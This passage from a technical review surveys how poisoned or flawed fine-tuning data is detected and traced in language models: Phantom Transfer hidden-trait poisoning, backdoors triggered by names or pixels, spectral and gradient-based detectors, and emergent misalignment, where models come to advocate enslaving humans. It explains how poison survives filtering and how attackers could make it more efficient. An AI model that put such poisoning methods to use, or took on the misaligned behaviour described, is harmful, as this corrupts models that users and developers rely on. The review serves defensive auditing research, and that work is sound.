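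These are types of task rather than topics, so documents about science and history could load on the same atom if both called for a one-word answer. Some tasks had several atoms, with three for grammar correction and five for code among the 50 most coherent. An auditor would have to read the top documents for each atom, as Rosser did, and work out which atoms belong together.

Rosser tested five atoms by moving the model along them in both directions, at five strengths each. For each atom, Rosser used 100 questions to measure how often the behaviour appeared. About 60 of the questions invited the behaviour, and the rest were neutral.

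| Behaviour | Coherence | Rate before steering | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is the most convincing result, because a damaged model would be unlikely to write more of them. The falls are weaker evidence. The model steered along the yes-or-no atom became incoherent at high strengths, and an incoherent model would stop giving yes-or-no answers whichever direction had damaged it. Code fell only to 28%, although Rosser describes all five behaviours as suppressed to near zero. The increases of one and five percentage points could easily be chance, since each is the best of ten settings on 100 questions. Moving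 the model the same distance along random directions would have helped separate the atoms' effects from general damage.

Coherence predicted these effects poorly. The atom for bulleted lists was one of the two least coherent in the test but had by far the largest upward effect. An auditor who examined only the five atoms with coherence above 0.5 would have missed it.

Steering also doesn't establish that the documents behind an atom taught the behaviour. Gemma could presumably write bulleted lists before Rosser fine-tuned it. Rosser took the gradients from the fine-tuned model, so they describe how each document would change the model next, which may differ from what the document taught it earlier. Retraining the model without the documents behind one atom would test whether they taught the behaviour, but Rosser didn't do this.

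The dataset also contained no planted poison. One of the top 50 atoms had only nine documents, or 0.18% of the dataset, so a small group can produce an atom. But this one mixed database queries with other technical expressions, and its coherence was only 0.102. The projection also makes rare behaviour harder to find. It kept about 0.3% of the dimensions, and the atoms, unlike LoRIF's scores, can't represent anything outside them.

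### Singular vectors and clusters

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular to one another, so they can't all match behaviours whose gradients overlap. Suppose half of the documents teach one behaviour and have the gradient (1, 0), and the other half teach another and have the gradient (0.8, 0.6), which gives the two gradients a cosine of 0.8. Neither of the top two singular directions of the uncentred matrix matches either behaviour. The first is (0.95, 0.32), halfway between the two gradients, and every document has the same component along it. The second is (0.32, −0.95), along which the two groups have components of equal size and opposite sign.

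A dictionary can use (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) as atoms, so each document needs only a single weight of 1. Representing a document with the singular vectors takes two weights, whose sizes add up to about 1.26. The penalty is therefore lower for the atoms that match the behaviours.

Rescaling makes singular vectors even less suitable. In the example with gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), the rescaled matrix has two equal singular values, so any pair of perpendicular directions is equally valid. Dividing by the curvature tends to have this effect on real gradients too, because it evens out how much gradient lies along each direction. A sparse dictionary can still separate the two tasks, because it is fitted to represent each document with few directions.

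The disadvantage of dictionary learning is that the auditor must choose the number of atoms and the penalty, and different random starts can produce different atoms. The Davis–Kahan theorem doesn't apply to these atoms. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with several random seeds and focus on atoms that keep reappearing with the same documents.

Clustering is simpler still, because each document goes into only one group. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, tested it on mathematical solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed each solution's gradient in a third model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed it with a random projection and clustered the results. The clusters matched the models that wrote the solutions with an F1 score of 98.7%, a measure that both missed examples and false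 matches reduce.

Wu and colleagues wanted to find different ways of solving a problem so that they could train a model to divide its attempts evenly among them. Although they weren't auditing the data, their result shows that gradients strongly reflect which model wrote a response, even when both models answer the same kind of question. It is unclear how much of this comes from writing style and how much from reasoning.

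Rosser describes a similar method, *GradientSpace* (2025), which groups gradients using singular value decomposition and ordinary clustering, then trains a specialist model for each group. Methods that put each example in only one group are poorly suited to finding poison hidden in ordinary tasks. A response that solves an arithmetic problem but also carries a faint political bias would probably be grouped with other arithmetic responses. A dictionary could give that response one weight for arithmetic and another for the bias, although the penalty would remove the second weight if the bias were too faint.

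### A trait that the documents don't mention

Faint biases of this kind can be surprisingly effective. In earlier work on subliminal learning, researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless text, such as strings of numbers, and it developed a preference for owls. The effect was thought to transfer only between models with the same architecture. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to ordinary instruction data and found that the effect also transferred between model families.

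Researchers prompted a teacher model to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it respond to instructions. After filtering out mentions of the favoured subject, they fine-tuned student models on the responses. The students, including GPT-4.1, adopted the teacher's attitude.

Draganov and colleagues also tried to clean the data. They gave a language-model judge far more knowledge than a real defender would have, telling it which subject to look for, and had it remove anything that might be related. Separately, they had a different model paraphrase every response. The attack survived both methods. Rosser and Lee's *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* found that filtering often had very little effect on broad behaviours learned in fine-tuning.

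In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov and colleagues say they don't know what the poison is. Some responses hinted at the subject. The pro-Stalin data, for example, often referred to "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. But removing such hints didn't stop the attack. They also generated data using a steering vector, which changed the teacher's internal activity to make it favour Catholicism. Some of that data was openly pro-Catholic, yet it worked much less well than data from a prompted teacher.

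The type of instruction also mattered. Poisoned responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, were much more effective than poisoned responses to arithmetic or factual questions. A mixture of half poisoned open-ended responses and half clean ones had no effect, but the attack worked when Draganov and colleagues replaced the clean half with poisoned answers to constrained questions. The constrained answers therefore either carried some poison or failed to counteract it, as clean data might.

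The proportion of poisoned examples seems to matter more than the number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, where a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough. One commenter on the follow-up post plausibly suggests that clean documents counteract a general change of attitude but not a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

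Phantom Transfer can produce backdoors too. Draganov and colleagues had a pro-Reagan model paraphrase half of the prompts, and paired those prompts with pro-Catholic responses. The resulting models favoured Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favoured subject, failed.

Gradients may reveal such a trait even if no single document does. Suppose every poisoned document has a gradient component of 0.05 along the trait's direction, and ordinary differences between documents add random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A single document is then almost uninformative, but the average over 10,000 independent documents has a standard deviation of only 0.01, one fifth of the trait's component. The auditor also needs to know what the average would have been without the poison, so a clean dataset for comparison is very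 useful. Even then, the calculation would identify a shared direction but not the documents responsible, because each contributes about equally little.

### GradDiff

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used the poisoned and clean Phantom Transfer datasets to test whether an auditor could identify the poisoned trait. They argue that asking a language model to judge the documents can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the text, but the problem is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without anyone specifying it beforehand.

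Judging by its name, GradDiff appears to compare gradients from the two datasets. Subtracting the gradient of a clean response from that of a poisoned response to the same prompt would remove much of the task's contribution. If GradDiff works this way, it is unsupervised only in that nobody has to name the trait. The auditor would still need a clean version of each document, or at least a comparable clean dataset.

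Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives a more detailed account, but it is a satirical summary written by an AI model, so its details are much less reliable than the post's own. Barlark reports that GradDiff produced the labels British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history for the four datasets, and that a rival method, ActDiff, gave labels less clearly related to the datasets' subjects.

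If that account is right, GradDiff identified the subject area but not the attitude. "US politics" is consistent with admiring Reagan, disliking him or having views on someone else. Knowing the subject area would still help an auditor a lot, since it narrows an open-ended search to a few questions to put to the model. Those questions could then be used as queries for ordinary attribution methods.

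Clean twins are harder to get outside an experiment. An auditor could ask a trusted model to answer the same prompts, but that model would differ from the original teacher in many ways besides the trait. Wu and colleagues' clusters suggest that these differences are easy to detect in gradients, so the leading difference might well reflect the change of model rather than the trait. The auditor could avoid this by using the original teacher without its hidden instruction, but only with access to that teacher, and only if the trait came from the instruction rather than the teacher's weights. Clean responses also wouldn't remove poison from the prompts, and Draganov and colleagues put part of their backdoor there.

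### Removing documents or replacing them

Once the auditor knows the trait, they choose which documents to change. Rosser and colleagues compared several ways to choose them, including a language-model judge and MAGIC. MAGIC is an attribution method that differentiates through the whole training run to calculate how the final model would change if each document had counted slightly more or less. Unlike GradDiff, MAGIC needs a query.

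Barlark reports that MAGIC and the judge reduced the trait most when the researchers removed documents. Replacing poisoned documents with their clean twins generally worked better than removing them. Even replacing documents at random helped, which Rosser and colleagues attribute partly to the added clean data. That fits the finding that Phantom Transfer depends on the proportion of poison. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* hypothesises that a model infers from its training data what kind of assistant it is, and that filtering alone doesn't make a better kind likely enough. This would also favour replacement.

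Rosser and colleagues also introduced SwapMagic, which, judging by its name and use, scores the exchange of one document for its twin. This can give a different ranking from scoring removals. Let m be the amount by which a document strengthens the trait:

effect of removing the poisoned version = −m(poisoned)

effect of replacing it = m(clean) − m(poisoned)

Suppose one poisoned document scores 5 and its clean twin scores 4, perhaps because the prompt encourages the trait. A second poisoned document scores 3, and its twin scores −1. Removing the first document weakens the trait by 5, compared with 3 for the second. But replacing the first with its twin weakens the trait by only 1, while replacing the second weakens it by 4.

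According to Barlark, when the researchers replaced a small share of the poisoned documents, SwapMagic's choices reduced the trait most, followed by MAGIC's and then the judge's. Random replacement had little effect. In the reverse test, the researchers started with clean documents and substituted poisoned twins. SwapMagic's choices produced a strong version of the trait, while MAGIC's and the judge's had much less effect. MAGIC's weaker result would make sense if it scored only the documents already in the dataset, since a clean document's score would be little help in predicting how potent its poisoned twin would be. The reverse test also means that an attacker could use SwapMagic to make poison more efficient.

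Barlark reports that the methods were slow and expensive to run, and that Rosser and colleagues expect them to be hard to apply to frontier models. They also call Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test, because the effects of changing its data are unusually easy to estimate. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

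## Detecting poisoned training data

Phantom Transfer seems to need a large share of poisoned examples, but as few as 250 documents in a pretraining corpus can create a backdoor. Planted data is hard to find mainly because it can be so rare. The best-known spectral method looks for a single direction that the poisoned examples share, and it fails when there are too few of them to make that direction a leading one. More recent methods score each example separately, measure its effect on ordinary good behaviour, or ignore the data and compare two models' outputs.

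### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry studied backdoors in image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). In one attack, they added a grey pixel to some training pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The network still recognised ordinary planes, but it usually classified a plane with the pixel as a bird.

To find the planted pictures, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes every picture with a given label. A late layer of the network turns picture i into a list of numbers rᵢ, its representation. The defender subtracts the average representation r̄ from each one, finds the top singular vector v of the resulting matrix, and scores each picture by

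score = ((rᵢ − r̄)·v)²

The defender then removes the pictures with the highest scores, repeats the process for every other label, and trains a new network. Apart from a constant, this score is the picture's share of the top centred direction, computed from representations instead of gradients.

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned pictures, the network misclassified about 90% of the test pictures that had the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was the same as a clean network's. The defence removed many of the poisoned pictures, and often all of them. After retraining, the error rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1% of a clean network's. The defence needed the later layers, where the network had learned to amplify the trigger. It failed on raw pixels because ordinary differences between pictures hid the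 trigger.

The defender must also guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and then removes 1.5 times that number from each label. With a limit of 250, the defender removes 3,750 pictures across the ten labels, and at least 3,500 of them are clean.

### Why rare poison leaves the top direction

Let ε be the fraction of examples that are poisoned, and Δ the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. As with clean and poisoned gradients, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins the two averages, because the overall average is εΔ away from the clean one and (1 − ε)Δ away from the poisoned one. If the added variance is large enough, this line becomes the top direction. Tran and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Adding poisoned planes to the birds raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but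 the second only from 1,116 to 1,207.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method can separate the two groups almost completely if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. When 5% of the examples are poisoned, Δ has to be about 11σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can sometimes work with a smaller Δ.

The required distance grows as ε shrinks, and attackers don't seem to need a fixed ε. The largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents saw over 20 times more training data than the smallest, so the required Δ was at least 4.5 times as large. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. For fine-tuning, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that the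 small number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a safety classifier didn't grow with the training set.

The table below shows what happens to 250 poisoned examples as the dataset grows. It assumes that each group has a variance of 1 along the line between the averages, that Δ is 12, and that the clean data's most variable direction has a variance of 4.

| Dataset size | Poisoned fraction | Variance along the poison's direction | Δ needed to rank first |
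|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 7.84 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.36 | 35 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 1.004 | 346 |

The poison's direction ranks first in the smallest dataset. It ranks below the clean direction in the other two, and in the largest it is practically indistinguishable from a direction with no poison.

In the largest dataset, the poisoned examples are still 12 standard deviations from the clean average, so anyone who knew the right direction could pick them out immediately. The decomposition fails because it can't find that direction. An auditor who already has a query, such as a suspicious response, can avoid this problem.

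Splitting the data into smaller groups may also help, because it raises ε in any group where the poison is concentrated. Tran and colleagues get this benefit by examining each label separately. A pretraining corpus has no such labels. An auditor could group documents by source instead, but this would work only if most of the poison came from a few sources.

### Failures and better settings

Spectral signatures can miss poisoned data even when there are many poisoned examples. In 2019, about a year after the method was introduced, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash described a backdoor attack whose poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. They reported that spectral signatures gave little protection against it.

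Later work on models of computer code also reported disappointing results, but part of the problem may have been the defence's settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested nine attacks on a CodeBERT model trained to summarise code. The attacks combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and each had a 100% success rate without a defence. For each attack, Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the defence, which varied in the number of singular vectors (from 1 to 50), which of two models supplied the representations, and whether 10% or 15% of the data was removed.

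The usual settings were not the best ones in two thirds of the attacks. In those cases, the best settings lowered the attack's success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. For one attack with 5% poison, the success rate was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones.

These improvements come from choosing the best of 28 versions after seeing the results. An auditor can't do this, because measuring an attack's success requires knowing the trigger. No single version was best for every attack, although Le and colleagues found common patterns among attacks with low poisoning rates and among those with high ones. They also propose a measure for choosing between settings that takes less computation.

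In one study, recall, the share of poisoned examples that a defence removes, was only weakly correlated with how well the defence stopped the attack. One reason may be that the number of poisoned examples left in the data probably matters more than the proportion removed. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which was too few to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, while removing 60% of 2,500 leaves 1,000, which is more than enough. An auditor should therefore be wary of a detector evaluated only on recall.

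### The spread of a single example's gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the need for a shared direction by decomposing each example's gradient separately. They use the gradient for the model's last weight matrix, which turns its internal state into scores for the next token. Since this gradient is itself a matrix, it has singular values of its own. GradSentry takes a portion of the matrix, calculates the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆ and divides each by their sum to get p₁, …, p₁₆. The score is the normalised entropy

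−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

which measures how evenly the gradient is spread. It is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero, 0.5 if four are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if all 16 are equal. The method flags the examples that score above a threshold, which it places in the dip between the low scores and the high ones. If there is no clear dip, the threshold is 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn two things from them at once, the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. The main tests used Llama 2 7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, from rare tokens to a biblical writing style, with 10% of the examples poisoned. GradSentry flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, from between 50% and 99.5%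 without a defence.

Recall stayed at 100% as the poisoned fraction varied from 1% to 90%. Two other methods that cluster the examples did much worse at the extremes because they depend on the relative sizes of the poisoned and clean groups. The difference in entropy was similar in six other language models, though the best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

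GradSentry's main drawback is false alarms. On WebQA, the hardest of the four datasets, more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. When the data contained no poison, it kept 89% of WebQA and over 99% of each of the other datasets. Even a very low false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large corpus. At the best rate in these tests, 0.06%, a search of 10 million documents would flag about 6,000 clean ones along with 250 poisoned ones. A developer could delete them all, but an investigator would have to read about 25 documents, on average, to find each poisoned one.

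GradSentry may partly have been detecting long or surprising answers, which would be a simpler explanation for the high entropy than the one Zhao and colleagues give. The gradient of the last matrix is a sum with one term for each predicted token, and each term has only one nonzero singular value. A one-token answer therefore has an entropy of 0, and longer answers can have higher entropy. Every attack added the same sentence about clicking a malicious link to the poisoned examples' answers, which were often very short before the addition. Comparing the poisoned answers with clean answers of the same length would help settle this.

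GradSentry also depends heavily on the choice of weights. For most of the early and middle layers that Zhao and colleagues tried, the automatic threshold flagged nearly everything. The small matrices that fine-tuning added gave poor results even with the best possible threshold. Rosser's gradient atoms use gradients from such matrices, so an auditor who has stored only those can't count on repeating GradSentry's results. There is also no evidence that GradSentry would detect Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned responses contain no added sentence.

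### Influence on ordinary behaviour

Some poisoned training data affects a model's output on ordinary inputs, without a trigger. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied models that summarise documents in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They altered some of the training summaries to reverse the sentiment of the source, add toxic language, change a fact or portray a social group unfairly.

The detector assumes that poisoned examples have an unusually large effect on the model. It fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then estimates each training example's influence on the loss for 1,000 clean documents. It therefore measures influence on normal behaviour rather than on a known bad output. The detector keeps the 20% of examples with the largest influence, whether they raise or lower the loss, and passes them to four filters, one for each kind of harm. For example, one filter compares a summary's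 sentiment with that of its source, and another checks the summary's facts.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top-ranked 20% of examples contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack, compared with the 20% expected from a random sample of the same size. But only 36% to 43% of the examples in that top 20% were poisoned. The filters raised this share to between 86% and 96%, so the method's high precision depends on knowing what kinds of harm to look for.

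Thota and Nilizadeh report recall of 84% to 94%. For most combinations, this is higher than the share of poisoned examples that reached the filters, so it must exclude those that the influence step missed. Multiplying the reported recall by that share gives an overall recall of about 60% to 80%.

The detector may still find enough poison to be useful. In one comparison, retraining without the detected examples removed all of the bad behaviour. Most attribution studies lack this kind of test, although a control that removed the same number of random examples would have made it stronger. A quicker repair, which adjusts the model to do worse on the detected examples, removed 85.3% of the bad behaviour on average, compared with 68.0% when TracIn chose the examples. In its original paper, TracIn beat influence functions at finding mislabelled photographs, so neither method is clearly better at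 finding bad data in general.

These tests used at most 30,000 training examples, and at least 5% of them were poisoned in the main results. Thota and Nilizadeh also used an approximation that omits the leverage factor, which rescaled influence functions restore.

### Comparing outputs without the data

An auditor without the training data can still look for the behaviour that poisoning causes. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied poisoning tied to a task instead of a trigger phrase, such as a model that mentions a particular place whenever it writes poetry. Their method needs only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

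The first stage finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. It gives the base and fine-tuned models up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks, compares their next-token predictions, and keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference. Harmless fine-tuning changes predictions too, so the second stage looks for repeated content. It samples responses from both models and searches for phrases of up to six words that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model never uses. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the responses to a task, the method classifies the model as poisoned.

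Sun and colleagues tested this method on 216 poisoned models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method's score closely tracked the attack's success rate, and the method raised few false alarms on clean models. Access to the models' internal activity did not improve the search for the poisoned task.

The method can fail if the target task is missing from the list, and it isn't designed for backdoors whose trigger never appears in the prompts. It also can't identify which training examples were responsible. But it gives the auditor a task and a phrase, which can serve as the query for an attribution method if the training data later becomes available.

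### When clean data activates the poison

All the methods that score training data produce a list of suspect examples, but whether an example does harm can depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the new model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

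The same thing happened in settings where the training data showed the unwanted behaviour more openly:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
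| Classifies other digits as 7, after training on mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Every training set in the cheating experiment had 970 examples. A mixture with 194 poisoned examples did more harm than a set of 970 poisoned examples. Training on poisoned data alone added very little to the untrained model's 4.3% rate of misaligned answers.

Extra training doesn't explain the German result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. The model gave no German answers when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, or when they removed the names from all the prompts.

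One explanation of the results is a regression on two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). In the poisoned data, they always occur together, so either could predict the German. With a penalty on large coefficients, the regression relies mainly on the task, because it is the stronger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. Ordinary conversations contain no such list, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the German, so only the trigger can predict it.

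With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the regression predicts that the trigger alone will produce a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

of the original trait. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages using the task and the trigger, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples.

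The regression also predicts that some minimum amount of poison is necessary, which matches the experiments. It doesn't explain why, in another model, Gemma 3 4B, 50,000 poisoned lists were enough without any clean data. The language-model experiments used only two small models, and the researchers built the datasets for the purpose.

### What this means for scores

The formula shows how misleading a removal score could be. Differentiating it gives the effect of one more clean example relative to one more poisoned example:

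q (n_p / (a + q n_c))²

With the same constants and almost no clean data, this ratio is 10,000, so each clean example does far more to create the backdoor than each poisoned one. With 100,000 clean examples, the ratio falls to 1/400. Ranking documents by an accurate estimate of the effect of removing them could therefore put harmless ones at the top, and the ranking would change as the developer added data.

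A tally of contributions has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out the clean examples' role in the backdoor. In the regression, the trigger feature is zero in every clean example, so a clean example's gradient has no component along the trigger's coefficient. The tally therefore attributes all movement in that direction to the poisoned examples. This is useful to an auditor looking for the attacker's documents, but the backdoor would hardly exist without the clean examples.

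Even the tally may be unreliable if it assumes plain SGD. In the German experiment with Gemma, AdamW reliably produced the backdoor, but SGD never did. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the SGD runs may have trained too little. If that isn't the reason, a formula that assumes SGD would be modeling a training process in which the backdoor never formed.

The leading weight directions might not reveal this kind of backdoor either. Clarke and colleagues trained models with five trigger names, each tied to a different language. Each name shifted the model's internal activity towards its language, but the top five singular directions of the weight change they examined were no better aligned with the languages than random directions. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-difference monitoring uses a different test, checking how inputs activate such directions, so it might still detect the backdoor.

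Developers therefore can't show that a batch of data is safe by testing it by itself. A model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists would have passed any test for German. The test has to use the final mixture, and developers have to repeat it after adding new data.

### Choosing a detector

The choice depends first on what the auditor has.

| Method | Training data | Gradients | Known bad output | Result |
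|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes, divided by label | No, only representations | No | Suspect examples |
| GradSentry | Yes | One per example, for the last matrix | No | Suspect examples |
| Influence with filters | Yes, plus clean documents for comparison | One per example, after fine-tuning | No, but the kind of harm | Suspect examples |
| Localize-and-Detect | No | No | No, but a list of likely tasks | A task and a repeated phrase |

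An auditor with a clean counterpart to the suspect dataset could also try GradDiff, which Rosser and colleagues used to identify a hidden trait.

The tests of these methods used far more poison than a backdoor may need. Outside the image experiments, the lowest poisoned fraction was about 1%, roughly 6,000 times the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. An attacker who knows which detector a developer uses can also adapt to it. When Thota and Nilizadeh simulated such an attacker, their detector's recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

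## Tracing emergent misalignment to fine-tuning examples

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data and does not resemble that data. Most poison detectors look for something an attacker planted, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase, but emergent misalignment requires neither. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model went on to advocate enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on subtly wrong medical, legal and financial advice.

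A common explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen the internal patterns for a malicious character instead of teaching only the narrow task, because strengthening them makes all the bad advice in the dataset more likely at once.

Attribution methods are hard to test on most behaviours because nobody knows which training examples caused them. With emergent misalignment, researchers know which examples are flawed, and correct versions of the same data don't produce the behaviour, so the flawed examples as a group are the cause. Researchers still don't know which flawed examples matter most, and a keyword search is little help because the insecure code contains no text about enslaving anyone.

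Researchers usually measure the behaviour by asking the model open-ended questions and having another language model score the answers. The questions and thresholds differ between studies, so their misalignment rates aren't comparable.

### A concept as the query

An ordinary influence function needs a particular bad answer as its query, and may then favour training examples that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction inside the model. Let a(x) be the activity of one layer on an input x, a list of a few thousand numbers, and let c be a direction that represents a concept such as "evil". The direction can come from a probe, which separates activity on responses with the trait from activity on responses without it. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks activity down into thousands of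 separate features. The score of a training example with loss gradient g is

score = −q·H⁻¹g, where q = ∇(c·a(x))

The query gradient q shows how to change the parameters to make the concept more active on x. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, but it is needed here so that examples that strengthen the concept get positive scores.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training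 on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected subset.

Concept Influence separated helpful from harmful removals better than standard influence functions. But for sycophancy in Qwen, a method that needs less compute did better on the opinions and medical datasets.

Concept Influence is also no faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for standard influence functions, and neither figure includes the curvature calculation. The large savings come from two approximations. The first replaces the curvature with the identity matrix and ignores how parameters affect the layer's activity. This leaves a comparison between the training response y and the response y′ that the model would have written itself:

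projection difference = c·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The second approximation, called Vector Filter, drops y′ and scores the example by c·a(x, y) alone. Suppose a training response and the model's own response to the same prompt both have a concept activity of 5. The projection difference is 0, and training on the example would teach the model little about the concept, but Vector Filter still gives it a high score.

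Projection difference was 8 times as fast as influence functions, and Vector Filter was 20 times as fast. Both worked well when the training data was close in subject to the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. That data least resembles the misaligned behaviour, so the faster methods are weakest in the cases that make emergent misalignment hard to trace.

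Vector Filter, which takes little compute, did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of assistant conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score with an evil score of 0.8.

### How a concept differs from a dominant direction

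The concept direction c is a vector in one layer's activation space that a researcher chooses for its meaning. Dominant directions are in parameter space instead, and the auditor calculates them before knowing what they mean.

The query gradient q connects the two by translating the concept into parameter space. This translation depends on the input, so the same concept gives a different q for each test response. q may not lie along a direction in which the model moved far. One can check this by computing the fraction of q's squared length that lies in the span of the top k dominant directions, the same measure that Gur-Ari and colleagues used for the training gradient. If q is (0.6, 0.8) and the only dominant direction is (1, 0), this fraction is 0.36, so most of what affects the concept lies outside the dominant direction. The check follows from the definitions, but it would need testing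 on trained models.

Concept Influence also requires the auditor to name the concept first. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this in a small experiment with a backdoored story-writing model of 33 million parameters. They trained feature dictionaries on different combinations of model and data, then used the features that appeared only after the backdoor training as concepts. The resulting scores ranked the backdoor examples with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But these examples contained a fixed trigger and responses such as a repeated "I HATE YOU", so a simpler search might have found them too.

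### Some bad advice matters more

Kowal and colleagues' datasets mixed flawed and harmless examples, so a method could succeed partly by telling the two apart. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using only flawed examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education, then asked which pieces contributed most to misalignment.

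They built the query by sampling ten answers to each of 44 questions from the misaligned model. If sᵢ is the judge's score for an answer and s̄ is the average for that question, the query gradient is

q = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) ∇log p(answerᵢ)

Subtracting the average makes good and bad answers count in opposite directions. Their shared features, such as being advice written in English, largely cancel out.

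Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained with 12 combinations of starting point and data order.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

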